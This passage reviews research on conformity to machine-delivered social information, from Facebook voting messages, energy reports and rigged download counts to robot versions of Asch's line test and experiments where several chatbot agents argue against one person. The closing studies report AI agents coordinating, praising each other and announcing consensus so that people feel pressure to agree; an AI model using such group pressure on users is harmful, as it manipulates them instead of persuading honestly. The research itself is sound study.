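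In another test, people expected a chatbot to understand more than it could, a mistake they also make about other people. For *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) played 327 students recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, the chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria will be open for another 30 minutes, but she finds the doors locked and replies in a neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot could not know that the doors were locked, but the participants tended to expect it to notice the sarcasm and respond accordingly.

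Petrasch and Jucks accept the novelty explanation and argue that CASA still applies to chatbots because the technology is still emerging. But about two thirds of their participants had extensive experience with chatbots, which suggests that familiarity does not quickly remove such expectations, although few had used the voice function much, so it may still have been new to them. The effects do seem likely to fade somewhat. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

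Knowing that they are talking to a machine also seems to affect people more than CASA implies. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that the AI outperformed humans only when the experimenters labelled it as human. If people reacted to social cues as automatically as Reeves and Nass thought, the label should have made little difference.

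## Computer messages that report what other people do

When a computer only reports what other people do, its influence depends on whether users follow those people. The computer doesn't need to seem human, so it matters little here whether people treat computers as social actors. The best evidence on accurate reports comes from two very large field trials, one on voting and one on electricity.

### The Facebook voting message

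*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on adult Americans who logged in to Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, 2 November. The researchers divided these people into three groups at random. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their News Feed with a reminder to vote, a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the Facebook users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

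The researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records, because people can click a button without voting. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among people who saw no message, or about four extra voters per thousand. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true number could be from one to seven per thousand. The message without pictures made no difference to turnout (0.00 points).

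The failure of the second message is more informative about conformity than the success of the first. Without the pictures of friends, the message had no detectable effect, even though it included the counter, a simple statement of a descriptive norm that passed ten million during the day. Pictures of friends add little evidence about whether voting is worthwhile, so normative influence is the better explanation for the extra votes. People may want to do what their friends do, and want their friends to know it. The pictures also led about 21 more people per thousand to click the button that told their friends they had voted.

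There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The group that saw no pictures was so small that the counter could have raised or lowered turnout by about five voters per thousand without the researchers detecting it. Familiar faces also attract attention, so the pictures may simply have made more people notice the reminder.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The direct estimate is much less than four per thousand of 60 million people because it assumes the message had no effect on anyone the researchers could not match to a voting record. The estimate for close friends is harder to accept. Each close friend who was shown the message raised a user's turnout by 0.22 percentage points, more than half the effect of seeing the message oneself. But the message increased turnout among those friends by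 only about four in a thousand, so most of their influence must have come from something else they did, such as talking about the election or clicking the button. The researchers also say they chose the cut-off for a "close" friend arbitrarily.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. They matched 15 million users to voting records from 13 states. Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to get both a banner and News Feed stories about friends who had voted, and 73.91% among users assigned to get neither, a gap that chance could explain. When the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), or two to three extra voters per thousand. This average includes people who never logged in that day.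 Among those who did, the effect was about 3.5 extra voters per thousand, close to the 2010 result.

Both experiments found a small effect that was only just distinguishable from zero. The repeat can't confirm that friends' faces made the difference, because nobody received the banner without them. The evidence for normative influence therefore comes only from the first experiment.

A few votes per thousand can still decide an election. Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that Facebook could show such a message only to people likely to support one candidate. The message would be true, and users would see nothing in it to object to.

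### Home energy reports

The company Opower used software to compare each household's energy use with that of similar homes nearby, and utilities mailed customers the results with tips for saving energy. In *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, Allcott (2009) evaluated a pilot with 80,000 households in Minnesota, some of which received the reports while the rest served as controls. Meters recorded energy use, so the results did not depend on self-reports. Monthly reports reduced energy use by 1.9% to 2.0%.

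The result was similar elsewhere. The journal version of *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) covered 600,000 households across the United States and found that the reports reduced electricity use by an average of 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price rise of 11% to 20% would. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, gives a range of 1.4% to 3.3% across twelve utilities and an average saving of 0.62 kilowatt-hours per household per day.

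How long the savings last depends on how long the reports keep coming. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, used daily meter readings and found that people cut back within days of a report's arrival but soon began to use more electricity again. At that rate, the savings from the first few reports might have disappeared in well under a year. But households that stopped receiving reports after two years went on saving about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, according to J-PAL, while households that continued to receive them saved 50% to 60% more than that. By then, people had presumably formed habits or replaced a few appliances.

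Informational influence probably explains more of this effect than of the voting message's effect. A family reads the report at home, and the neighbours never learn whether the family responded. If similar houses use a third less electricity, that is good evidence of waste worth looking for. Normative influence doesn't require an audience, though, and some people will dislike using the most electricity on the street even if only they know it.

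Much of the effect may also come from regular letters making people think about electricity, rather than from the comparison with neighbours. In 2013 Daniel Schwartz and colleagues reported an experiment in which households received postcards saying only that they were taking part in a study of electricity use. These households used 2.7% less electricity, more than the Opower average, and went back to normal when the study ended. The postcard result can't explain savings that continue after the letters stop, but it makes it risky to attribute the whole 2% to the comparison.

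### Households that already do better than average

Telling people the average has a drawback because many of them are already doing better. Someone who learns that she uses less electricity than her neighbours also learns that she could use more without being unusual. If people conform, she should increase her use towards the average, just as heavy users reduce theirs.

In a 2007 study, Wesley Schultz and colleagues hung notices on the front doors of about 290 households in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Over the following weeks, heavy users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but light users increased theirs by 0.89 kilowatt-hours a day. That increase is larger than the average Opower household's saving.

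Half of the households also received a hand-drawn smile if they had used less than average or a frown if they had used more. Among light users who got the smile, the increase shrank to 0.24 kilowatt-hours, no longer distinguishable from zero. The smile gave them a reason not to move towards the average. Psychologists use the term "injunctive norm" for information about what people approve of, as distinct from a descriptive norm.

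Some of the increase among light users may have been regression to the mean. A household that used little electricity in one fortnight, perhaps because the family was away, will tend to use more in the next, regardless of the message left on its door. This can't explain the effect of the smiley face, because the researchers chose at random which households received one. But the groups were small, and the experiment is better evidence that approval helps than of how much harm comes from showing people only the average.

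Opower adopted the idea and printed approving labels and smiling faces on its reports. In its trials, Allcott found that the tenth of households that had previously used the most electricity cut their use by 6.3%, while the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3%. The reports therefore did not lead light users as a group to use more electricity, but they had almost no effect on them. The office walking app would risk discouraging its most active users, because an employee who learns that she walks twice as far as her colleagues may decide to take the bus.

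### Download counts and the Music Lab experiments

Facebook and Opower reported behaviour that their reports had not influenced. On many websites, however, the counts shown to visitors have influenced the choices being counted. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab to study this effect. Its 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

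One person in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero. If popularity depended only on the music, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight worlds.

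A song's success varied more between the worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. The researchers measured this unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If a song took 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair contributed four percentage points. The gap between hits and flops was also wider when people saw the counts. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the screen.

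The best songs, as judged by the people who chose without seeing counts, still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could finish almost anywhere. In a 2007 article for the *New York Times*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 on quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only an even chance of finishing in the top five.

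The download counts changed which songs people downloaded but had little effect on how many they downloaded. In the first experiment, every thousand people made about 1,160 downloads with counts and 1,100 without. In the second, they made about 1,410 with counts and 1,520 without. So a seller who displays download counts may shift customers from one product to another without increasing total sales.

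This is almost purely informational influence, because the visitors were strangers who could not see one another or respond to anyone's choice. Using the counts was also sensible, since the typical visitor listened to only one song and had no other guide to which of the 48 was worth the time. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2012 and concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If they are right, Music Lab changed people's behaviour without changing their taste.

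### Turning the chart upside down

The download counts in the first two experiments were accurate, though partly the result of luck. In *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) falsified the counts in a further experiment with 12,207 people. They let a true ranking form and then inverted it, so that the most popular song got the download count of the least popular, the second most popular got that of the second least popular, and so on. They showed new visitors these counts as if they were real.

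Most songs that had gained a false lead kept attracting downloads, and most that had lost a real one stayed down. But the very best songs climbed back over time, and people in the inverted worlds downloaded less music overall, presumably because they kept following the chart to songs they didn't like.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, offers an explanation for this kind of recovery. Many people choose the most popular option, but some choose the best one instead. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives later visitors more reason to choose it, until it takes the lead. This requires enough people to recognize the better option. People can judge a song in three minutes, but buyers of vitamin supplements and voters weighing economic policies may never find out which option is better, so a false lead could last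 much longer.

The inverted chart also shows why false counts are hard to clean up. A month after the swap, much of a bad song's total came from real downloads, and deleting the invented ones would leave those in place.

### One false vote on a comment

A deception much smaller than an inverted chart can also have an effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news website where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments a single false up-vote and others a single false down-vote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

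A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the average score on the site as 1.9, so other users added only about half a point to each comment that received a false up-vote. The effect on the most successful comments may matter more, because a false up-vote made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, which few comments did.

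False down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some users added further down-votes, but even more voted the comment up, apparently to correct a score they thought unfair. Friends of the comment's writer were especially quick to do so. Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, suggested in the MIT News article *How online ratings affect your judgment* that the asymmetry might reflect a friendly culture on that site.

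A later experiment on Reddit supports his doubt. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, gave random votes to new posts and found that an up-vote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, while a down-vote lowered it by 5.15%. So users do not always correct a bad score. But Reddit shows posts with higher scores to more people, so a false vote there could affect a post's final score by changing how many people see it, without changing anyone's opinion of it. Glenski and Weninger point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) that the site in the earlier experiment ordered its comments only by time. That experiment is therefore the better test of whether votes influence judgment.

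The false up-vote might have changed people's opinions, or it might have attracted cheerful people who vote everything up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how the researchers checked this. They followed the same users across many comments and compared how often they voted with whether they voted up or down. The false votes increased voting but did not seem to attract a different type of voter, and the share of up-votes rose within groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

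This influence is harder to classify as informational or normative than the influence in Music Lab. One anonymous up-vote puts little social pressure on anyone, so most strangers probably treated it as a hint of quality. Friends who rushed to repair a low score were showing loyalty more than either kind of conformity. According to MIT News, the herding effect also varied by topic, appearing in comments on politics, culture and business but not in those on economics, information technology and general news. With so many topics to compare, some of that pattern could be chance.

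A single vote had a measurable effect in this experiment, whereas a single opponent had almost no effect on people judging lines in Asch's. This is probably because few readers have a firm view on whether a comment deserves a point. The researchers cast only one false vote per comment, but an operator with many automated accounts could cast hundreds.

### Invented activity notices on shopping sites

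Online shops have a commercial reason to tell customers what other shoppers are doing. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used an automated browser to search about 11,000 popular shopping websites for designs that steer or deceive customers. They found 313 notices about other shoppers, such as a message that Abigail from Michigan had just bought a stereo system, or that 35 people had put an item in their cart.

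The researchers then read the code behind the pages and could show that 29 of the notices, on 20 websites, were deceptive. Most of these sites used a random number generator, for instance to make up how many people were "currently viewing" a product, and others had written fixed messages into the page. The clothing site thredUP generated its notices from fictitious names and places, and always described the items as just sold.

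About 93 in every thousand notices were proven fakes, and fewer than two in every thousand websites showed them. The true numbers are surely higher, because Mathur and colleagues could not check notices produced by a shop's own server and left them out of the count. They also found 22 companies that supply such notices to shops. Two of these openly advertised that they could invent orders, and one had a page titled "Fake it till you make it". Consumer law in the United States and the European Union already forbids fake notices of this kind.

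Mathur and colleagues did not measure whether the notices increase sales. The best available figure comes from Qubit, one of the 22 companies, which published an analysis in 2017 of 6,700 experiments on its clients' websites. It reported that messages about other shoppers raised revenue per visitor by 2.3%. Qubit sells these messages and has no reason to understate their effect, so the figure is probably near the upper end for a typical shop. Since customers can't tell a true notice from a false one, an invented notice should work about as well, at least until they become suspicious.

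When a shopping site reports that "Abigail from Michigan" bought a stereo, the influence on other shoppers is mainly informational, because they have little reason to care about a stranger's approval. They take her purchase as a sign that the stereo is good or may soon sell out. If the site produced her name with a random number generator, the message is not evidence of either.

### The dispute over publication bias

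The trials of the voting message and the energy reports were very large, but most studies of norm messages have been far smaller. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect, and in a small sample only a large estimate is statistically significant. The average published effect is therefore exaggerated, though researchers disagree on how much.

In a 2022 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured how much published trials exaggerate the effect of "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented and include norm messages. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points. Across all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, with 23 million participants in total, the average increase was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the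 gap to selective publication combined with small samples.

The same year, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a sharper exchange. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues had pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04, which is compatible with no effect. Mertens and colleagues had warned that severe bias could reduce their estimate to 0.08, so the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Maier and colleagues also accepted that results varied widely and that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

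Both analyses mix norm messages with different techniques, such as changing the default option on a form. Reviews of norm messages alone are not much more encouraging. In 2015 David Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 trials in which researchers told students, often by computer, how much their peers really drink, and judged the effects too small to matter in practice. A 2025 meta-analysis of norm messages about health, led by Trisevgeni Papakonstantinou, found a small average effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

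Some large trials have found that norm messages have an effect. In the clearest, a British trial from 2011, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues added a sentence to letters sent to people who were late paying their tax. Saying that nine out of ten people pay on time brought in about 13 more payers per thousand within 23 days. Adding that the reader was in the small minority who had not yet paid raised the increase to about 51 per thousand. The second version works mainly by telling people that they stand out, which looks a lot like normative influence. The recipients were also unusually good targets for such a message, because they knew that they owed the money.

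Even large trials can mislead if the places that volunteer first are unusual. In 2015 Allcott compared 111 Opower trials covering 8.6 million households, and found that the first ten overpredicted how well the reports would work in the rest. Each trial was sound and nobody had hidden any results, but the utilities that signed up early tended to have customers who cared more about the environment, and the reports worked best there. The companies and governments that agree to test messages from AI systems may likewise be the ones where those messages work best.

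## Robots in Asch's line-judging test

A robot can sit at a table, look at the same lines as everyone else and say its answer aloud, so it can replace one of Asch's confederates in a way a desktop computer could not. Several teams have tried this since 2014, with participants who could see that the rest of the group were machines. If social reactions to machines are as automatic as Reeves and Nass thought, robots that all give the same wrong answer should still lead people to give it too.

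### Adults and robots judging lines

Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand reported in *A peer pressure experiment* (2014) that people conformed to a group of humans but not to a group of robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 23 students answered after four human actors and 19 answered after four Naos, humanoid robots about 58 cm tall. Each robot had its own outfit and the recorded voice of one of the actors, to make it seem like an individual. Two more groups of 18 did the tasks alone.

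The students judged 15 easy sets of lines and 15 hard ones, and gave the past tense of English verbs. The actors or robots always chose a wrong line and always formed the past tense with "-ed", even when this produced a word like "runned". The table gives the share of verbs to which the students added "-ed".

| Type of verb | Alone | After robots | After actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted past tenses, such as "dived" and "dove" | 39% | 43% | 59% |
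| Only an irregular past tense, such as "ran" | 6% | 11% | 27% |

The actors raised the figure by about 20 percentage points for both types of verb. The robots raised it by four or five points, which chance could explain. On the easy lines, students made errors 2% of the time alone and 1% of the time after hearing the robots' answers. The robots clearly had less influence than the actors, but the groups were too small to show that the robots had none. For verbs with two accepted past tenses, the results are compatible with the robots having anywhere from halved to tripled the odds of an "-ed" answer.

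In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) kept closer to Asch's procedure and used his line lengths. They tested 60 adults in Plymouth, England: 20 alone, 20 with three human confederates and 20 with three Nao robots as confederates. The confederates gave a wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half to add some social pressure.

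The human confederates cut the odds of a correct answer by about four fifths, and 83% of the wrong answers matched theirs. Adults who sat with the robots did no worse than those who judged alone. The robot result is stronger evidence than the New Zealand result because its confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about two fifths in the odds of a correct answer.

### Children and the same robots

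Vollmer and colleagues repeated the test with 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the three robots. According to figures that the University of Plymouth released at the time, children tested alone gave the right answer 87% of the time, and those tested with the robots did so 75% of the time. Of the wrong answers given with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answer. If the children had been guessing between the two wrong lines, about half would have matched. The children did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots were not just distracting them.

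Vollmer suggested to Bower, a reporter for *Science News*, that children may see a robot as a "social character" rather than a machine. The children may also have felt that the robots shared some of the authority of the adult who ran the test in the school and called it an "eye test".

Part of the difference between children and adults could come from what the experimenters told them. The adults read an information sheet saying the research was about visual discrimination in humans and robots. This gave them an obvious reason to dismiss a robot's wrong answer as the result of poor vision. The children received no such sheet. No children took the test with human confederates either, so we can't tell whether they followed the robots as readily as they would have followed other children.

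Vollmer's employer, Bielefeld University (2018), suggested that the adults may also have resisted because the robots were small. But in a study published earlier that year, adults followed much smaller robots on a different task.

### A card game with no obvious answer

Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita also found no significant conformity in a line test, even when the robots coordinated their movements. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues at Yale (2018) suspected that robots had failed to influence adults because the robots' answers were plainly false, so they replaced the lines with a version of the card game Dixit, in which players match a word to a picture. Each of their 30 participants played with three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toy robots 15 cm tall.

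Each round began with a word, such as "irony", and the player chose the best match from six whimsical drawings. The robots appeared to do the same on their own tablets. A shared screen then showed how many votes each drawing had received, without names, and the player could keep or change their choice. Afterwards, a fourth robot, on video, gave the correct answer, and the screen showed everyone's final choice by name. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same drawing, always a reasonable one that the player had not picked.

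Half of the participants saw the robots' first choices before making their own final choice, while the other half, the control group, saw only the drawings again. In the six critical rounds, participants who saw the robots' choices changed their own 29% of the time, compared with 6% in the control group.

Asking for two answers makes the result easier to interpret. The first answer records what a player thinks before learning what the robots chose, and the control group shows how often players change their minds anyway. The difference between the two groups, about 23 percentage points, is the robots' influence. Players can also follow the robots without saying anything they believe is false, because no drawing is obviously wrong. On Asch's easy lines, someone who trusts her own eyes can conform only by giving an answer she thinks is wrong, and she would do that mainly to fit in.

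Most of the influence in the card game seems to have been informational. When the experimenters asked players why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of a majority, and none mentioned peer pressure. In one critical round, where the word was "control", every player chose a picture of a hand holding a tornado, and none changed it when the robots disagreed. But on a rating scale, players who saw the robots' choices reported feeling more pressure than the control group did, and those who felt more pressure changed their answers more often.

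Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues tried to measure informational and normative influence separately in a follow-up with 63 people, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (2021). They varied how much players learned about the robots' answers and whether players knew they were in the minority. Players conformed more when they had more information, which the researchers took as a sign of informational influence. They also conformed more, and felt more pressure, when they knew they were outnumbered, which the researchers took as a sign of normative influence.

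The second inference is weaker than the first because learning that three others chose differently puts pressure on a player but is also evidence that the player is wrong. A cleaner test would keep that information the same and vary only whether the robots see the player's final answer, much as Asch let some of his subjects write their answers down.

### After the robots had been wrong

The fourth robot gave the correct answer at the end of every round, and the other three were right in only half of the critical rounds, so Salomons and colleagues could see how people reacted to bad advice. Players who had followed the robots and been right followed them again in the next critical round 55% of the time. Players who had followed them and been wrong did so 29% of the time, and 56% of these players never followed the robots again.

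Salomons and colleagues conclude that the robots' mistakes destroyed the players' trust. One player wrote that they followed the majority at first but later disregarded the robots, which were mostly wrong. But players who had kept their own answer in one critical round followed the robots in the next about a quarter of the time, so 29% is no lower than usual. The robots may have gained as much trust from their correct answers as they lost from their mistakes. Players changed only about 26 answers in all the critical rounds, so the gap between 55% and 29% could also be due to chance.

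If people do stop following robots that make mistakes, this protects them only when they find out about the mistakes, as the players did at the end of each round.

### Why ambiguity makes a difference

People might ignore a group of robots on one task and follow it on another because they are surer of their own answer on the first. Suppose a woman has to choose between two lines, and three robots, each independently right 60% of the time, all pick the same one. If she was 99% sure of the other line, she should still be about 97% sure, because her odds fall only from 99 to 1 to about 29 to 1. If she had no idea which line was right, the robots should make her favour their answer, even if all three ran the same program and so counted as one source.

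The answers of three people with normal eyesight are much better evidence about easy lines, since each person is right about 99% of the time. The difference between people's and robots' influence in the line test may therefore have less to do with fitting in than it seems. Adults may have ignored the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop because they didn't mind standing out in front of robots, or because they doubted that robots could judge lines. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their participants thought the robots could see.

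Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Beckner and colleagues included lines that were hard to judge and verbs with two accepted past tenses, and their robots had no significant effect on those either. The groups may have been too small to show an effect. It's also possible that ambiguity increases conformity only when people value a robot's opinion, and native English speakers have little reason to ask a robot whether to say "dived" or "dove".

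The word "ambiguous" also has two different meanings in these studies. The hard lines in New Zealand had a correct answer and the robots never gave it, so a student who looked carefully would tend to disagree with them. In the card game, the robots always chose a drawing that made sense. Players also had a second chance to answer, and in some rounds the robots changed their own answers to show that this was allowed. People probably find it easier to change an answer when the rules let them, although the control group had the same chance and rarely changed theirs.

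Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese compared groups of computers, robots and humans in a line-judging experiment from 2016. According to the summary in *Mind in the Machine* (2018), harder questions increased conformity, but the type of agent did not always matter. The results support the idea that uncertainty leads people to conform to machines. They are hard to reconcile with the Plymouth result, where adults followed people and ignored robots on the same kind of task.

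In a later experiment, reported in *Under Pressure*, Hertz and Wiese (2018) gave people an analytical task and a social one. On the analytical task, people conformed about equally to computers, robots and humans. On the social task, they conformed more the more humanlike the group was. It seems more likely that people consider whether that kind of agent would know the answer than that machines simply can't make them feel awkward, which should have reduced machines' influence on both tasks. *Mixing It Up* (Hertz, Shaw and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to five groups with different proportions of humans and machines. Other researchers cite it as evidence that people trust artificial agents more on analytical tasks than on social ones.

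Brandstetter preferred a social explanation. In his doctoral thesis, *The Power of Robot Groups*, he argues that the robots in New Zealand failed because students did not feel they belonged to the robots' group. In a second experiment, he first formed a group of people and a robot. The robot then influenced which words people used, and they kept using those words after it had left the room. This lasting change looks more like conversion than compliance, but copying a word is a much smaller concession than denying what one sees. The result also fits the other explanation, because working with a robot lets people find out that it is competent.

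Robots may have more normative influence in other settings. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) objected in *Adults still can't resist* that Vollmer's adults had faced an all-robot group, whereas robots are more likely to be a minority among people. They ran Asch's test with a robot in the minority and concluded that such a robot can induce normative conformity in adults. Much of the pressure in a mixed group may come from the people, though. In *Active Peer Pressure In Human-Robot Interaction*, Katsila (2018) had robots say aloud whether they agreed with a person's choice, which increased conformity in many conditions. Snap, Crackle and Pop only announced their own answers, so they put less pressure on people than robots that also commented on a person's choices would.

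### Experiments since 2024

An experiment from Ghent University in Belgium fits the pattern from the card game. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, had 17 students and researchers sit between two Furhats, which are robot heads with projected faces. In each of 21 rounds, the participant chose which of two words better described some pictures, heard both robots' choices and could then change their answer. The team had used a survey of 60 other people to select pictures that both words fitted about equally well.

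Participants took about 1.4 seconds longer to decide when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did. They changed their answer 22.7% of the time when both disagreed, but in only 1% to 3% of rounds when one robot agreed with them. Having a partner had a similar effect in Asch's experiment, although Asch's subject and his partner were still outnumbered, while one robot's support put the Ghent participant in the majority.

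Pusceddu and colleagues also tested whether people would be more likely to follow a robot that seemed to understand human values. One robot talked about the pictures in terms of human experience, such as how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other talked about their colours. Most participants noticed the difference, and they rated the first robot as more loyal, but they were no more likely to follow it.

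The 22.7% figure comes from only 15 changed answers in 66 rounds. Some participants might have changed their minds without hearing the robots, as players in the Yale control group did 6% of the time. The researchers also recruited participants in person from their own building, and such recruits may be more cooperative than most people. No group did the task with human partners. Pusceddu and colleagues cite another 2025 study as evidence that people prefer to follow human peers. In that study, children received advice from two kinds of robot during a group task.

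According to the recent review *More Isn't Always Better*, people likewise conform less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but informational conformity to robots increases on uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), another review, adds that robots can influence people without addressing them. In one experiment it describes, people stated an opinion, and watching two robots reach a consensus then affected their confidence. In another, people's liking for a topic changed more after they watched a robot persuade another agent than after the robot tried to persuade them directly.

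It is less clear that several robots have more influence than one. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), a study of 73 people, found that participants were more receptive to one robot than to a group, and that the small Nao persuaded them better than Pepper, a larger robot from the same manufacturer. The study tested persuasion by argument, which is not the same as conformity. But in Asch's experiment, one opponent had almost no effect and three had a large one. If one robot influences people more than several do, people are not treating the robots as a crowd.

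## One person facing several chatbots

A group of robots requires several machines, but a single LLM can play any number of characters in a chat window at almost no extra cost. Chatbots also give arguments, whereas the robots in most line-judging tests only announced their answers. This makes the chatbots' influence harder to interpret, because someone who adopts the view of three chatbots may have been persuaded by their arguments. An experimenter has to keep the arguments the same to find out whether the number of chatbots has its own effect.

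### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had adults from an online panel discuss in a group chat whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. Participants knew that the other members of the chat were AI agents. Each participant talked to one, three or five agents, but all of them got the same arguments in the same order, with multiple agents taking turns to present them. The agents argued for the participant's side on one topic and against it on the other. Another AI agent hosted the chat, introducing the topics and asking for opinions. Participants rated their opinions on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after the discussions.

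When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position. People who faced one agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it, a shift too small to distinguish from no change. The gap of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But each group had only about 31 people, so the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

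In Song and colleagues' study, three agents influenced opinions about video games more than one agent did, but there was no sign of a difference for self-driving cars (p = 0.92). The researchers ran four tests of opinion change, one for each topic, one for agents that agreed and one for agents that disagreed. Two showed a difference, but they grouped the same answers in different ways, so neither confirms the other.

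Opinion change in the five-agent group did not differ significantly from that in either of the other groups. Song and colleagues show the five-agent average only in a plot. They suggest that five opponents provoked reactance, the resistance people feel when persuasion seems to threaten their freedom. But they did not measure reactance, and their results do not show that the fourth and fifth agents reduced the effect. The simpler explanation is that influence levels off after the third opponent, as it did in Asch's groups.

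Earlier experiments conflict on whether several agents persuade people better than one. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites a 2009 study by Noriyuki Fujiwara and colleagues in which additional persuading agents made people feel more alienated and less inclined to agree. It also cites another study in which several virtual agents could persuade people better than a single agent, especially when people watched the agents persuade each other.

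A single chatbot can be more effective than it was here. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion with another person by talking to one chatbot. Those whose chatbot consistently opposed them changed their opinions more than those whose chatbot supported them or presented both sides, but they also tended to trust it less.

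Song and colleagues found that when the agents in the first experiment agreed with the person, people's opinions moved away from the middle of the scale by an average of 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Only the difference between three and five was statistically significant. If more agreeing voices strengthen an opinion, three agents should have had a larger effect than one.

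### How much pressure people felt

The number of agents had a more consistent effect on how much pressure participants felt than on their opinions. Participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that they felt they had to agree with the agents, and that they accepted the agents' opinion without being persuaded. On self-driving cars, the average rating was 3.1 with one agent and 3.8 with five. On video games, it was 2.9 and 3.7.

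Song and colleagues found no significant difference in informational influence, and conclude that groups of AI agents exert normative influence but not the informational influence that human groups have. This would reverse the pattern in most earlier research on computers and robots, where people followed machines mainly for information. Unanimity also did not seem to make the agents' case more credible. When the agents disagreed with participants, 32% of participants found one agent's arguments convincing, compared with 27% for three agents and 36% for five.

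However, the questions do not separate the two kinds of influence well. A person who gave in to pressure could also agree with "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", one of the statements meant to measure informational influence. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in informational influence.

Most people also denied feeling any pressure when asked directly. One of 31 people with a single agent reported some, as did four of 33 with three agents and six of 30 with five. One person in the five-agent group compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Two people in the three-agent group mentioned the host, which had pointed out that all the other agents agreed with each other.

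The host's remark is a problem for the experiment because a host cannot announce a consensus when there is only one agent. The agents in the larger groups also praised each other's points. The arguments were the same, but people in the larger groups saw a united group as well as more agents. Five agents that never referred to one another might have put less pressure on people.

Age may also account for some of the pressure. Participants in the five-agent group were 32 years old on average, compared with 38 or 39 in the other groups. Within the five-agent group, each additional year of age was associated with a pressure rating about 0.035 points lower on the topic of cars. At that rate, the age difference would explain about a third of the gap in felt pressure between the five-agent and one-agent groups on that topic.

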